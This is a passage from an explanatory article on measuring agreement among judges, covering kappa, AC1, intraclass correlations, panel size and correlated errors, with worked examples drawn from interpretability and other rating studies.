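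The imaginary judges from the early layers are right 95 percent of the time, and their AC1 is 0.89. Two people who accepted a random 92 percent of the same features without looking at them would have an AC1 of 0.83. Kappa separates the two pairs more clearly, at 0.33 for the judges and 0 for the random pair. So a high AC1 is poor evidence that judges can recognise a bad explanation, which is usually what a validation study has to establish. Gwet's supporters are right that a low kappa doesn't prove that the judges were careless, but that is a reason to show the whole table or include more bad explanations rather than to replace kappa with AC1.

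Kappa and AC1 scores should not be read on the same scale. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of hip and knee replacements, counts 0.80 or more as excellent on both. When most cases fall in one category, a pair of judges could easily reach 0.80 on AC1 but score far below it on kappa.

### Where the thresholds come from

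Content analysts commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to Klaus Krippendorff's observation in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. Computational linguists later applied the threshold to kappa and to data used for quite different purposes.

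Reidsma and Carletta tested whether a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data by simulating 3,000 items with known correct labels. They corrupted the labels to imitate human judges, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and scored it on the rest against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the simulated judges made random mistakes, the network did better than its score against the corrupted labels suggested, even when kappa was low, because it had learned to ignore the noise. When the judges overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the corrupted labels could be too high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak.

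The same distinction applies to a panel judging explanations, where a shared preference for simple labels can do more harm than random mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. For explanations, that could simply mean reading the split verdicts and checking whether the same judge always says yes.

The other popular scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch describe these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing a single example.

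In that example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, each sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43 percent of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the 69 New Orleans patients. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, while the other neurologist called only 44 certain. Cohen's formula gives kappas of about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients. Both are "fair" on the scale, but that label may be too generous when treatment depends on the diagnosis.

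Both scales are conventions, and neither accounts for prevalence or the consequences of a mistake. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to compare two methods that differ a lot, but far too low if a safety decision depends on whether one feature tracks deception. A researcher can still use 0.800 as a target, but should explain why it is high enough for the claim.

### How uncertain is a coefficient?

A coefficient from a small study may also exceed a threshold by luck. Liu and colleagues, who report more about their judges than most, provide a good example. Their two researchers rated each explanation's plausibility on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. The researchers agreed on whether the explanation passed for 37 of the 40 features (92.5 percent), with a kappa of 0.826.

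These numbers are enough to recover the expected agreement:

expected agreement = (0.925 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 0.57

They even pin down the likely table. With 40 features and three disagreements, the figures fit if one researcher passed 27 explanations and the other 28. They would then have agreed on 26 passes and 11 failures. (The same figures would result if passes and failures swapped places.)

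A rough standard error for kappa comes from treating each feature as a separate draw and expected agreement as fixed:

standard error ≈ √[0.925 × (1 − 0.925) / 40] / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.10

The 95 percent interval for kappa, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 0.64 to the maximum of 1. So the data are compatible with almost perfect agreement, but also with a kappa below 0.667, where content analysts would normally discard the verdicts.

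Even that interval is a little optimistic, because the method works poorly with only three disagreements. An exact interval for 37 agreements out of 40 runs from about 80 to 98 percent, which corresponds to kappas between 0.53 and 0.96. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.77. The kappa of 0.576 for the "equivalent", "shift" and "break" verdicts is no more certain. Its interval runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.78, or from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

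Some papers report that a kappa is significantly greater than zero. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss this test as irrelevant, since data can be better than chance and still much too unreliable to use. They prefer to estimate how likely it is that the true alpha falls below the required minimum. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing, and alpha was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff bootstrapped this result by drawing 10,000 random samples from the pairs of ratings and recalculating alpha each time. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated about a 1 percent chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95 percent chance that it was below 0.80.

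Their interval is much narrower than the one for the 40 features, partly because of how they drew the samples. Five people who rate the same article produce ten pairs, and the method treats each pair as separate evidence. But if the article is ambiguous, many of those pairs will disagree for the same reason. Drawing whole articles would probably have given a wider interval.

This is also why more judges can't fully make up for having too few items. A third judge would triple the number of pairs of verdicts from 40 to 120, but they would all concern the same 40 features. If those features happened to be unusually easy, the third judge would find them easy too. Adding features reduces the effect of that kind of luck directly, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features. At the same rates of agreement, Liu and colleagues would have needed about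 145 features for an interval of 0.10 on either side of their kappa.

The speech study by Bamgbose and colleagues shows the effect of having more items while the number of judges stays at three. For whether the emotion in a voice suited the text, there were 46 clips, and the interval for alpha ran from 0.40 to 0.77. For whether the speed was appropriate, there were 128 clips, and the interval ran from 0.61 to 0.80, about half as wide. Finding out whether three other linguists would have agreed equally well would take more judges, not more items.

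Researchers can also choose the number of items in advance. The scintigraphy study took its sample size from a table that Julius Sim and Chris Wright published in 2005. The researchers wanted a 90 percent chance of showing that kappa was higher than 0.50, at the usual 5 percent significance level, and the table gave 59 cases. The number needed depends on how high the researchers expect the true kappa to be and on how common each verdict is, so 59 is not a general minimum. Showing that kappa is higher than 0.70 would normally require many more cases.

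The rarer a verdict is, the more features judges need to rate. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a program for coding texts, recommends a simpler rule, which is to include enough items to expect at least five chance agreements in every category. If two judges each reject half of the features, they will reject the same one by chance a quarter of the time, so 20 features are enough. The 40 features in Liu and colleagues' study fall just short, with about four chance agreements on the rarer verdict. If each judge rejects only one feature in ten, chance agreement on a rejection falls to one in a hundred, and the rule calls for 500 features. Few teams could have people read that many, so it is usually easier to add explanations that are likely to be wrong and report their results separately.

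## How is agreement measured when judges give graded scores?

Basic kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale it counts a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. For graded scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the scores that comes from real differences between items. One version is the formula for the reliability of one judge's score, σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(c) + σ²(v)]. Other versions leave out leniency, σ²(c), or reduce the error when the study averages several judges' scores.

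### Six versions of the ICC

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe six versions of the intraclass correlation and apply them all to the same 24 scores, given by four judges who each scored six items. The judges put the items in a similar order, but one judge's average score was 7.7 and another's was 2.5. The variance is 2.56 for real differences between items, 5.25 for differences in the judges' leniency, and 1.02 for everything else.

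| Version | Who judges each item | What counts as error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | Different judges | Leniency and the rest, which the data can't separate | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1) | The same judges | σ²(c) + σ²(v) | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | The same judges | σ²(v) | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,k) | Different judges | As for ICC(1,1), divided by k | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,k) | The same judges | [σ²(c) + σ²(v)] / k | 0.62 |
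| ICC(3,k) | The same judges | σ²(v) / k | 0.91 |

A 1 after the comma means the ICC describes a single judge's score, and a k means it describes the average score of k judges, here four.

ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, meaning whether judges give an item the same score. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) measure consistency, which is unaffected by constant differences between judges. In the example, consistency is much higher than agreement because most of the disagreement is about strictness. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-judge versions because a consistency ICC higher than the agreement ICC shows a systematic difference between judges.

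ICC(1,1), the one-way version, is for nested designs, in which each item has its own judges. In those designs, differences in leniency spread out the items' average scores, and the one-way formula subtracts an allowance for this. Here the same four judges scored every item, so their leniency shifted every average equally and the formula subtracted too much. ICC(1,1) therefore came out lower than ICC(2,1), although both estimate the same share of variance.

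*Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) gives an example in which three judges score ten counsellors and differ only in leniency. The second judge always gives two points more than the first and two fewer than the third. The ICC is 1.00 if leniency doesn't count as error. If it does, the one-way ICC is 0.18 and ICC(2,1) is 0.36. Readers therefore need to know which ICC a paper reports.

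### Which version fits which study

Absolute agreement matters when a study compares scores with a fixed threshold, such as Liu and colleagues' pass mark of 4 out of 5, because a strict judge would pass fewer explanations. Consistency is enough if the study only compares explanations with each other and the same judges score all of them.

Shrout and Fleiss argue that consistency can be an appropriate measure of reliability for judges, while the statistician John Bartko argued in 1976 that it never is. In their example, one set of judges does all the ratings and the researchers correlate the average ratings with another variable. If every judge became a point stricter, the correlation would stay the same, so counting leniency as error would make the ratings look less reliable than they are for that purpose. The same applies when researchers use human ratings to check an automatic interpretability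 score, as long as they report a correlation and the same people rate every feature.

Many studies fall between the crossed and nested designs because their judges score only partly overlapping sets of features. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) extend the ICC to these cases in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. For comparisons between features, they count part of σ²(c) as error. That part is zero if every judge scores every feature, and it grows as the overlap shrinks, because one feature may then outrank another only because its judges were more generous. With no overlap, agreement and consistency are the same.

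Shrout and Fleiss tied consistency to studies with fixed judges, meaning that the judges in the study are the only ones whose opinions matter. Ten Hove and colleagues think that judges in a reliability study should rarely, if ever, be treated as fixed. Even people recruited for convenience are a sample from a wider group. The two authors who judged features for Kissane and colleagues were such a sample, since readers want to know whether other competent people would accept the same features. The formula for ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, still works with sampled judges when the question is whether other judges would rank the features similarly.

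Whether to report the reliability of a single judge or of the panel's average depends on how researchers will use the scores. Shrout and Fleiss discuss a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The average rating had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's rating had a reliability below 0.30. The investigator reported only the 0.90 and drew conclusions about single observers. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they found that a large panel's average ratings were reliable and concluded that any one reader can reliably tell how good a label is.

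### How high is high enough?

Domenic Cicchetti and Sara Sparrow proposed the most popular scale for interpreting the ICC. As *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* summarises it, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, are stricter. They call ICC values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They also apply these labels to the whole 95 percent confidence interval rather than the estimate. In one of their examples, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent". They recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three judges.

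Neither scale is very useful unless a paper says which version of the ICC it used. On Cicchetti's scale, the same 24 scores in Shrout and Fleiss's example have poor, fair, good or excellent reliability, depending on the version. Koo and Li themselves say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. They want authors to report the version, the software and the confidence interval.

### Nine judges who hardly agreed

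A recent interpretability study shows how much these choices affect the interpretation. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) organises statistics about the parts of neural networks into structured records called Manifestation Units. A language model uses the records to answer questions such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" Judges rated conversations about two networks, one that generates faces and one that classifies images, from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence.

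Fifteen people took part, with nine judges for each system. They described themselves or were classed as beginners, intermediates or experts.

| Average score | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face network, all qualities | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Face network, correctness | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Face network, specificity | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Image classifier, all qualities | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

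Chouman and colleagues report more about agreement than almost any other study of this kind. These are their averages over the seven qualities:

| Measure | Face network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC(2,k), nine judges | 0.377 | 0.353 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Exactly the same score | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Scores within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |

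Every ICC in the table is poor on both scales. But Chouman and colleagues argue that the judges differed in calibration, not at random. They say experts were consistently stricter than beginners, which lowered the ICC even though the judges agreed on which explanations were better. They also cite the high rate of scores within one point of each other as strong practical agreement.

The percentages don't support this. Suppose judges ignored the explanations and drew their scores at random, giving a 1 two percent of the time, a 2 six percent, a 3 seventeen percent, a 4 thirty-seven percent and a 5 thirty-eight percent. Their average would be 4.03, close to the real average of 4.01 for the face network. Two such judges would give the same score 31 percent of the time and be within one point 74 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 and 78.4 percent for the real judges. These frequencies are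 only an illustration, but the study's own Fleiss' kappa leads to the same conclusion. It is slightly negative, so the judges matched slightly less often than they would have if all their scores had been shuffled.

The argument about calibration is harder to dismiss. If leniency caused most of the disagreement, a consistency ICC would be much higher than 0.066, but the paper's appendix on agreement doesn't report one. It reports Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the image classifier. This W shows whether the judges ranked the seven qualities alike, such as coherence above usefulness, not whether they preferred the same explanations. Nine judges who ranked seven qualities at random would have an average W of 0.11, so the image classifier's 0.083 isn't evidence that the judges agreed on how to rank the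 qualities.

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the missing ICC. Like the one-way ICC, alpha treats judges as interchangeable, so it falls below ICC(2,1) when the same judges score everything and differ in leniency. If the total variance is 1 and nine judges score every item,

alpha ≈ [σ²(r) − σ²(c)/9] / [1 − σ²(c)/9]

For the face network, σ²(r) is 0.066 and alpha is 0.021, which makes σ²(c) about 0.41 and leaves 0.52 for σ²(v). The consistency ICC is then

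0.066 / (0.066 + 0.52) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation gives about 0.16 for the image classifier. The results are approximate because the calculation assumes that alpha was computed with equal steps between scores.

Chouman and colleagues are right that their judges differed in leniency, which seems to account for about two fifths of the variance in scores. But removing this effect only raises the ICC from 0.07 to 0.11, which is still very low. Half of the variance is disagreement about particular explanations, about eight times as much as the variance from real differences between explanations. The average of all nine judges' scores would rank explanations more reliably than one judge's scores, with a consistency of about 0.53.

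Expertise also probably explains little of the variation in leniency. If the scores were spread as in the illustration, individual judges' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With three judges at each level, the 0.41-point gap between beginners and experts could easily be due to which judges happened to be in each group. The larger gap for the image classifier, 0.65 points, is no more conclusive, because those judges seem to have differed even more in leniency. Larger studies are needed to show whether experts are stricter.

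Differences in leniency also affect the study's main claim from these ratings, that the average score was above 4. With differences this large, a different nine judges could easily have given the face network an average 0.4 points higher or lower.

### When all the explanations are equally good

The ICC can be low because the judges were careless or because the explanations are all about equally good. Statisticians call the second case a restricted range.

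Tinsley and Weiss give an example in which three judges rate ten counsellors on a nine-point scale but use only 3, 4 and 5. Their scores are within one point of each other in 27 of 30 comparisons, yet ICC(2,1) is −0.07. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the counsellors really were alike or the judges avoided most of the scale.

Restricted range is a plausible defence of the Manifestation Unit study, because one system wrote all the explanations of each network from similar records. With the spread of scores assumed above, the explanations' true values would have a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points. But the judges' disagreement about particular explanations, after removing differences in leniency, would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is a lot on a five-point scale, so restricted range can't be the whole problem.

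Even a successful defence would limit what the study could claim. If the explanations differ too little for nine people to tell them apart, the study couldn't use the judges' scores to identify the best explanations or to test whether an automatic measure picks out the better ones, since there would be few differences for the measure to predict.

Tinsley and Weiss suggest asking the same judges to rate items that are known to vary. For explanations, researchers could mix in labels that belong to other features. Suppose that judges' disagreement about particular items has a variance of 0.5. If the explanations' true values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the consistency ICC is 0.11. If the added labels raise that standard deviation to 1 and the judges are as careful as before, the ICC rises to 0.67. A high ICC would show that the judges can recognise a bad label, but not whether they can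 rank the good ones.

Some researchers instead use an index that a restricted range doesn't lower. One that Tinsley and Weiss describe, by R. H. Finn, compares the variance of the scores that an item receives with the variance if judges used every point on the scale equally often:

r = 1 − (observed variance / chance variance)

The index is 0.93 for the ten counsellors. But Tinsley and Weiss point out that people rarely use a scale so evenly, which makes the index too high. On a five-point scale, the chance variance is 2. The scores of the imaginary judges who ignored the explanations and scored at random would have a variance of 0.97, so the index would be 0.52 even though their scores contain no information about the explanations.

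### What a negative ICC means

An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share can't be. To estimate σ²(r), the formula takes the variation between the items' average scores and subtracts the amount that disagreement alone would produce. If the averages vary less than that, the result is below zero. For example, if one judge gives two outputs 5 and 6 and another gives them 6 and 5, both outputs average 5.5. The averages don't vary, but the judges disagreed on each output, so the estimate is negative.

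*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models produced better plans for a lung-cancer study when they had access to a package of research skills. Two experts rated the overall quality of 21 outputs on a seven-point scale, without knowing which setup had produced each one. The agreement ICC was −0.15 for a single expert's ratings and −0.36 for the average of both experts'.

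Yao and colleagues explain that negative estimates can occur in small samples when the outputs differ little compared with the disagreement between raters. A rough 95 percent interval for the single-expert ICC runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the estimate of −0.15 is compatible with no reliability or a little, and isn't evidence that the experts had opposite standards. The ICC for the averaged ratings is −0.36 because the formula for an average moves a negative estimate further from zero, not because averaging made the ratings worse.

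The two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, while outputs made with the skill package scored only 0.39 points higher than the others. Yao and colleagues conclude that the effect was smaller than the noise in the ratings. That comparison is a little too strict, because the 0.39 is a difference between averages of 18 and 24 ratings, and averaging cancels much of the noise. The confidence interval for the difference is a better test. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, which includes zero. The package may well have helped, but these ratings can't establish that or identify which of the 21 outputs was best.

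In the same study, reliability also differed between questions. Four reviewers without specialist knowledge split the outputs so that two rated each one. Because not every reviewer rated every output, Yao and colleagues calculated one-way ICCs. The ICC was 0.11 for quality but 0.45 for how risky an output seemed. With so few outputs, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a team asking judges about several qualities of an explanation should estimate the ICC for each one, because a single figure for the whole questionnaire could hide a question that the judges can't answer reliably.

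## How does a panel's verdict improve as judges are added?

An average of several judges' scores is more reliable than one judge's score because their errors partly cancel out. A majority vote improves on a single yes-or-no verdict for the same reason. Simple formulas predict both gains, but they assume that judges make mistakes independently. People who have read the same papers and think alike often make the same mistakes.

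### Averaging scores

If different judges' errors are unrelated, averaging over k judges leaves the variance of the items' true values, σ²(r), unchanged but shrinks the error variance, σ²(e), to σ²(e)/k. The error includes leniency if the study needs absolute scores. The reliability of the average is therefore

R = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(e)/k]

If ρ is the reliability of one judge's score, the same equation becomes

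R = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Here, judges take the place of questions. Solving for k gives the number of judges needed for a target reliability:

k = R(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − R)]

| Reliability of one judge | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Judges needed for 0.80 | Judges needed for 0.90 |
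|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 57 | 128 |

The last row uses the single-judge ICC for the face network in the Manifestation Unit study. For that study's nine judges, the formula predicts 0.39, close to the 0.377 the paper reports.

The formula also works backwards. For the 30 observers of interpersonal warmth, the average rating's reliability of 0.90 implies about 0.23 for one observer.

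A researcher who plans a panel this way needs a decent estimate of ρ. If a pilot study can only narrow ρ to between 0.3 and 0.6, the required panel size ranges from ten judges (at 0.3) to three (at 0.6).

A panel's average is also easier to agree with than a single person's rating, because it contains less noise. Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SHOE*, tested an automatic measure of how similar two descriptions of an action are, such as "lean on couch" and "sit on couch". Five people rated 500 pairs of descriptions. The measure's agreement with their average rating was 85.73 percent, while two individual raters agreed with each other 78.61 percent on average. Noack and colleagues present this as the measure surpassing human agreement, but the first figure compares the measure with an average, while the second compares individuals with each other. The rank correlations between raters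 ran from 0.53 to 0.72. If two raters typically correlate at 0.62, one of them should correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other four. A fair test would compare the measure with a person who is also scored against an average. The same applies when interpretability researchers compare an automatic score with a panel's average.

### When judges share an error

Adding judges doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make, and the Spearman–Brown formula doesn't detect it. Suppose judges score explanations, and the variance of one judge's scores is 1. Real differences in quality contribute 0.3, a preference for simple labels that every judge shares contributes 0.3, and individual noise contributes 0.4. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 0.6, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.82 for the average of three judges. But the formula counts the shared preference as part of the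 explanations' true values, and averaging reduces only the individual noise.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula in 1978 for how well a panel's average tracks the truth. As Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, state it, if one judge's scores correlate with the truth at v on average, and with another judge's scores at ρ, then

correlation of the average with the truth = v√k / √[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

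In the example, v is √0.3, or 0.55. Three judges raise the correlation to 0.64 and ten raise it to 0.68. Adding more judges can never raise it above v/√ρ, which is 0.71 here, even though the panel's reliability approaches 1. A study that reported only reliability would therefore appear to keep improving as it added judges, even though its scores hardly became more accurate.

Hogarth also showed that a less accurate judge can improve a panel more than a more accurate one, if the less accurate judge's ratings correlate less with those of the other judges. If two judges each correlate with the truth at 0.6 and with each other at 0.8, their average correlates with the truth at 0.63. Replacing one of them with a judge who correlates at 0.5 with the truth but only 0.3 with the remaining judge raises that figure to 0.68. This is a reason for a panel made up of a paper's own authors to include someone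 from another lab, even someone who knows the model less well.

Adding another judge is usually more useful than asking the same one again in a different way. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how well people estimate correlations, found that averaging estimates from more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging estimates from several methods of questioning. Returns diminished in both cases.

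### Majority votes

For yes-or-no verdicts, the probability that a majority is wrong follows from counting the ways it can happen. Suppose each judge errs 13 percent of the time, roughly the rate at which Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd workers differed from the dataset's labels on clear concepts. With three independent judges, either exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 0.046

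The majority is wrong 4.6 percent of the time with three judges, 1.8 percent with five, and 0.7 percent with seven.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to judges who vote independently. If each is right more than half the time, adding judges makes the panel more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The effect reverses when each is right less than half the time.

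The second half of the theorem matters even for good judges, because their error rate is an average over easy and hard features. Suppose judges err 5 percent of the time on nine features out of ten, but 85 percent of the time on the tenth, perhaps because its strongest examples are misleading. Their overall error rate is still 13 percent, but a majority of three is now wrong on 10.0 percent of features, and a majority of five on 9.8 percent. With more judges, the error rate slowly rises back towards 10 percent, because the panel already gets almost all the easy features right and becomes more likely to get the hard ones wrong.

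Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute describes the same pattern in groups of experts. When most tasks are easy for them and a few are difficult, moderately sized groups do better than larger groups or individuals. In the example above, five judges would have only a tiny advantage over fifty, so it isn't a reason to avoid a large panel. The gap between the expected 1.8 percent and the actual 9.8 percent matters more.

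### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

In the example with hard features, judges tend to be wrong about the same ones, and any two judges' errors correlate at 0.51. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources would be as precise as a given number of dependent ones. If k judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average error is

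(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average error of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
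| Limit | None | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, thirty judges provide less information than two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, which few researchers would notice, thirty provide less information than eight independent judges.

The formula resembles Spearman–Brown but uses a different correlation. Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between judges' scores and assumes that all of it comes from real differences between items, so a high value means the scores are reliable. The effective number uses the correlation between judges' errors, so a high value means the panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges.

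*Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (Ashton and Ashton, 1985) shows how this works with real people. Thirteen employees of the publisher Time Inc. forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in each of 14 years, making 42 forecasts each. Ashton and Ashton averaged the forecasts of every possible combination of people and compared the averages with actual sales.

| People averaged | Mean error | Best combination | Worst combination |
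|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52% | 3.85% | 20.24% |
| 2 | 8.89% | 3.79% | 17.46% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 3.81% | 14.92% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 3.94% | 12.61% |
| 13 | 7.19% | – | – |

Adding a second person provided about half of the total improvement, and averaging five people provided 85 percent of it. If the errors had been independent and centred on zero, averaging thirteen people would have cut the mean error to around 3 percent. The actual reduction was about what two independent forecasters would achieve.

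The best single forecaster was much more accurate than the average of all thirteen. But a team that relies on one judge rarely knows whether that judge is the best or the worst, and a second and third judge help most in that situation. Guessing who is best can also reduce accuracy. When Ashton and Ashton gave more weight to more senior employees, the forecasts were worse than with equal weights.

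Errors can overlap even more when the judges are language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent.

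Agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9 percent of those, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. People may well share fewer errors than models that learned from similar text, and some of the models' "errors" are probably defensible answers, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree. Still, a unanimous panel of any kind can be wrong far more often than independent judges would be.

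How strongly human judges' errors correlate in interpretability is an open question. Broomell and Budescu cite average correlations between experts of 0.60 in the *Time* study, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these are correlations between the experts' opinions, not their errors. Opinions also correlate strongly when all the experts are nearly right, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of judges.

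To estimate r, a researcher needs to know when each judge is wrong. If five people predict whether features will fire on the same passages, the researcher can correlate their mistakes. Ratings of plausibility don't allow this, because high agreement among the raters could mean that they are accurate or that they share an error. In forecasting data with known outcomes, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well their panel performed.

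### Double coding and tie-breakers

Instead of using a full panel, content analysts often have two people code a random sample of the material and one person code the rest. The two coders' agreement on the sample shows how reliable a single coder is. For *SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark for programs that evaluate literature surveys, two annotators independently labelled 280 randomly chosen units. The paper reports an overall alpha of 0.74, with 0.63 for judgments of structure and 0.79 for judgments of how critical a survey was.

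An alpha from double coding measures the reliability of one person's labels, so it applies to material that only one person coded. If two people had labelled everything and the researchers had averaged their scores, Spearman–Brown would put the reliability of the averages at about 0.85, treating alpha as an ICC. An interpretability team with 400 features and little time could have one person judge all of them and a second person judge a random 60 to estimate the reliability of the first person's labels.

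Another way to reduce the number of verdicts is to call in a third judge only when the first two disagree. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. If judges err independently 13 percent of the time, the first two disagree on 23 percent of items, so this design needs about 2.2 verdicts per item rather than 3.

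The resulting verdicts differ in reliability, though. When the first two judges agree, they are wrong 2.2 percent of the time, but when they split, the third judge decides alone, with the usual 13 percent chance of error. A study should therefore mark which verdicts a tie-breaker decided.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, used a version of this design. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 sets of stories and disagreed on the other 406. The organisers collected a third verdict for 208 of those 406 and left out the rest. Leaving sets out saves money but removes difficult cases, so the remaining sets are easier on average than the original 1,237. An interpretability study that did this with features would overestimate how many are interpretable.

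### Why very small panels must be unanimous

Psychologists and nursing researchers face a similar task when they write a questionnaire. They ask experts whether each question belongs in it, and call the result content validity. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed asking each expert whether a question is essential. His content validity ratio is

CVR = (number who say "essential" − N/2) / (N/2)

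where N is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone says "essential" and 0 if exactly half do. Lawshe's table of minimum values requires panels of five, six or seven to be unanimous and allows one dissenter in a panel of eight.

The reason is that experts can agree by chance. If k experts answered at random, each would say "essential" half the time. The probability that all k say it is 0.5ᵏ, and the probability that at least k − 1 do is (k + 1) × 0.5ᵏ.

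| Panel size | All say yes by chance | At most one says no by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four judges can't rule out coin-tossing even if they all agree. Five to seven can do so only if they are unanimous, and eight can do so with one dissenter.

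Mary Lynn's 1986 guidance for nursing researchers is more lenient. It accepts panels as small as three, requires unanimity on panels of up to five and allows a dissenter on panels of six or more. Six judges tossing coins would produce at least five yes votes about 11 percent of the time. A rough 95 percent interval around five yes votes out of six stays just above one half, unlike the interval around four out of five, but such intervals are unreliable for panels this small.

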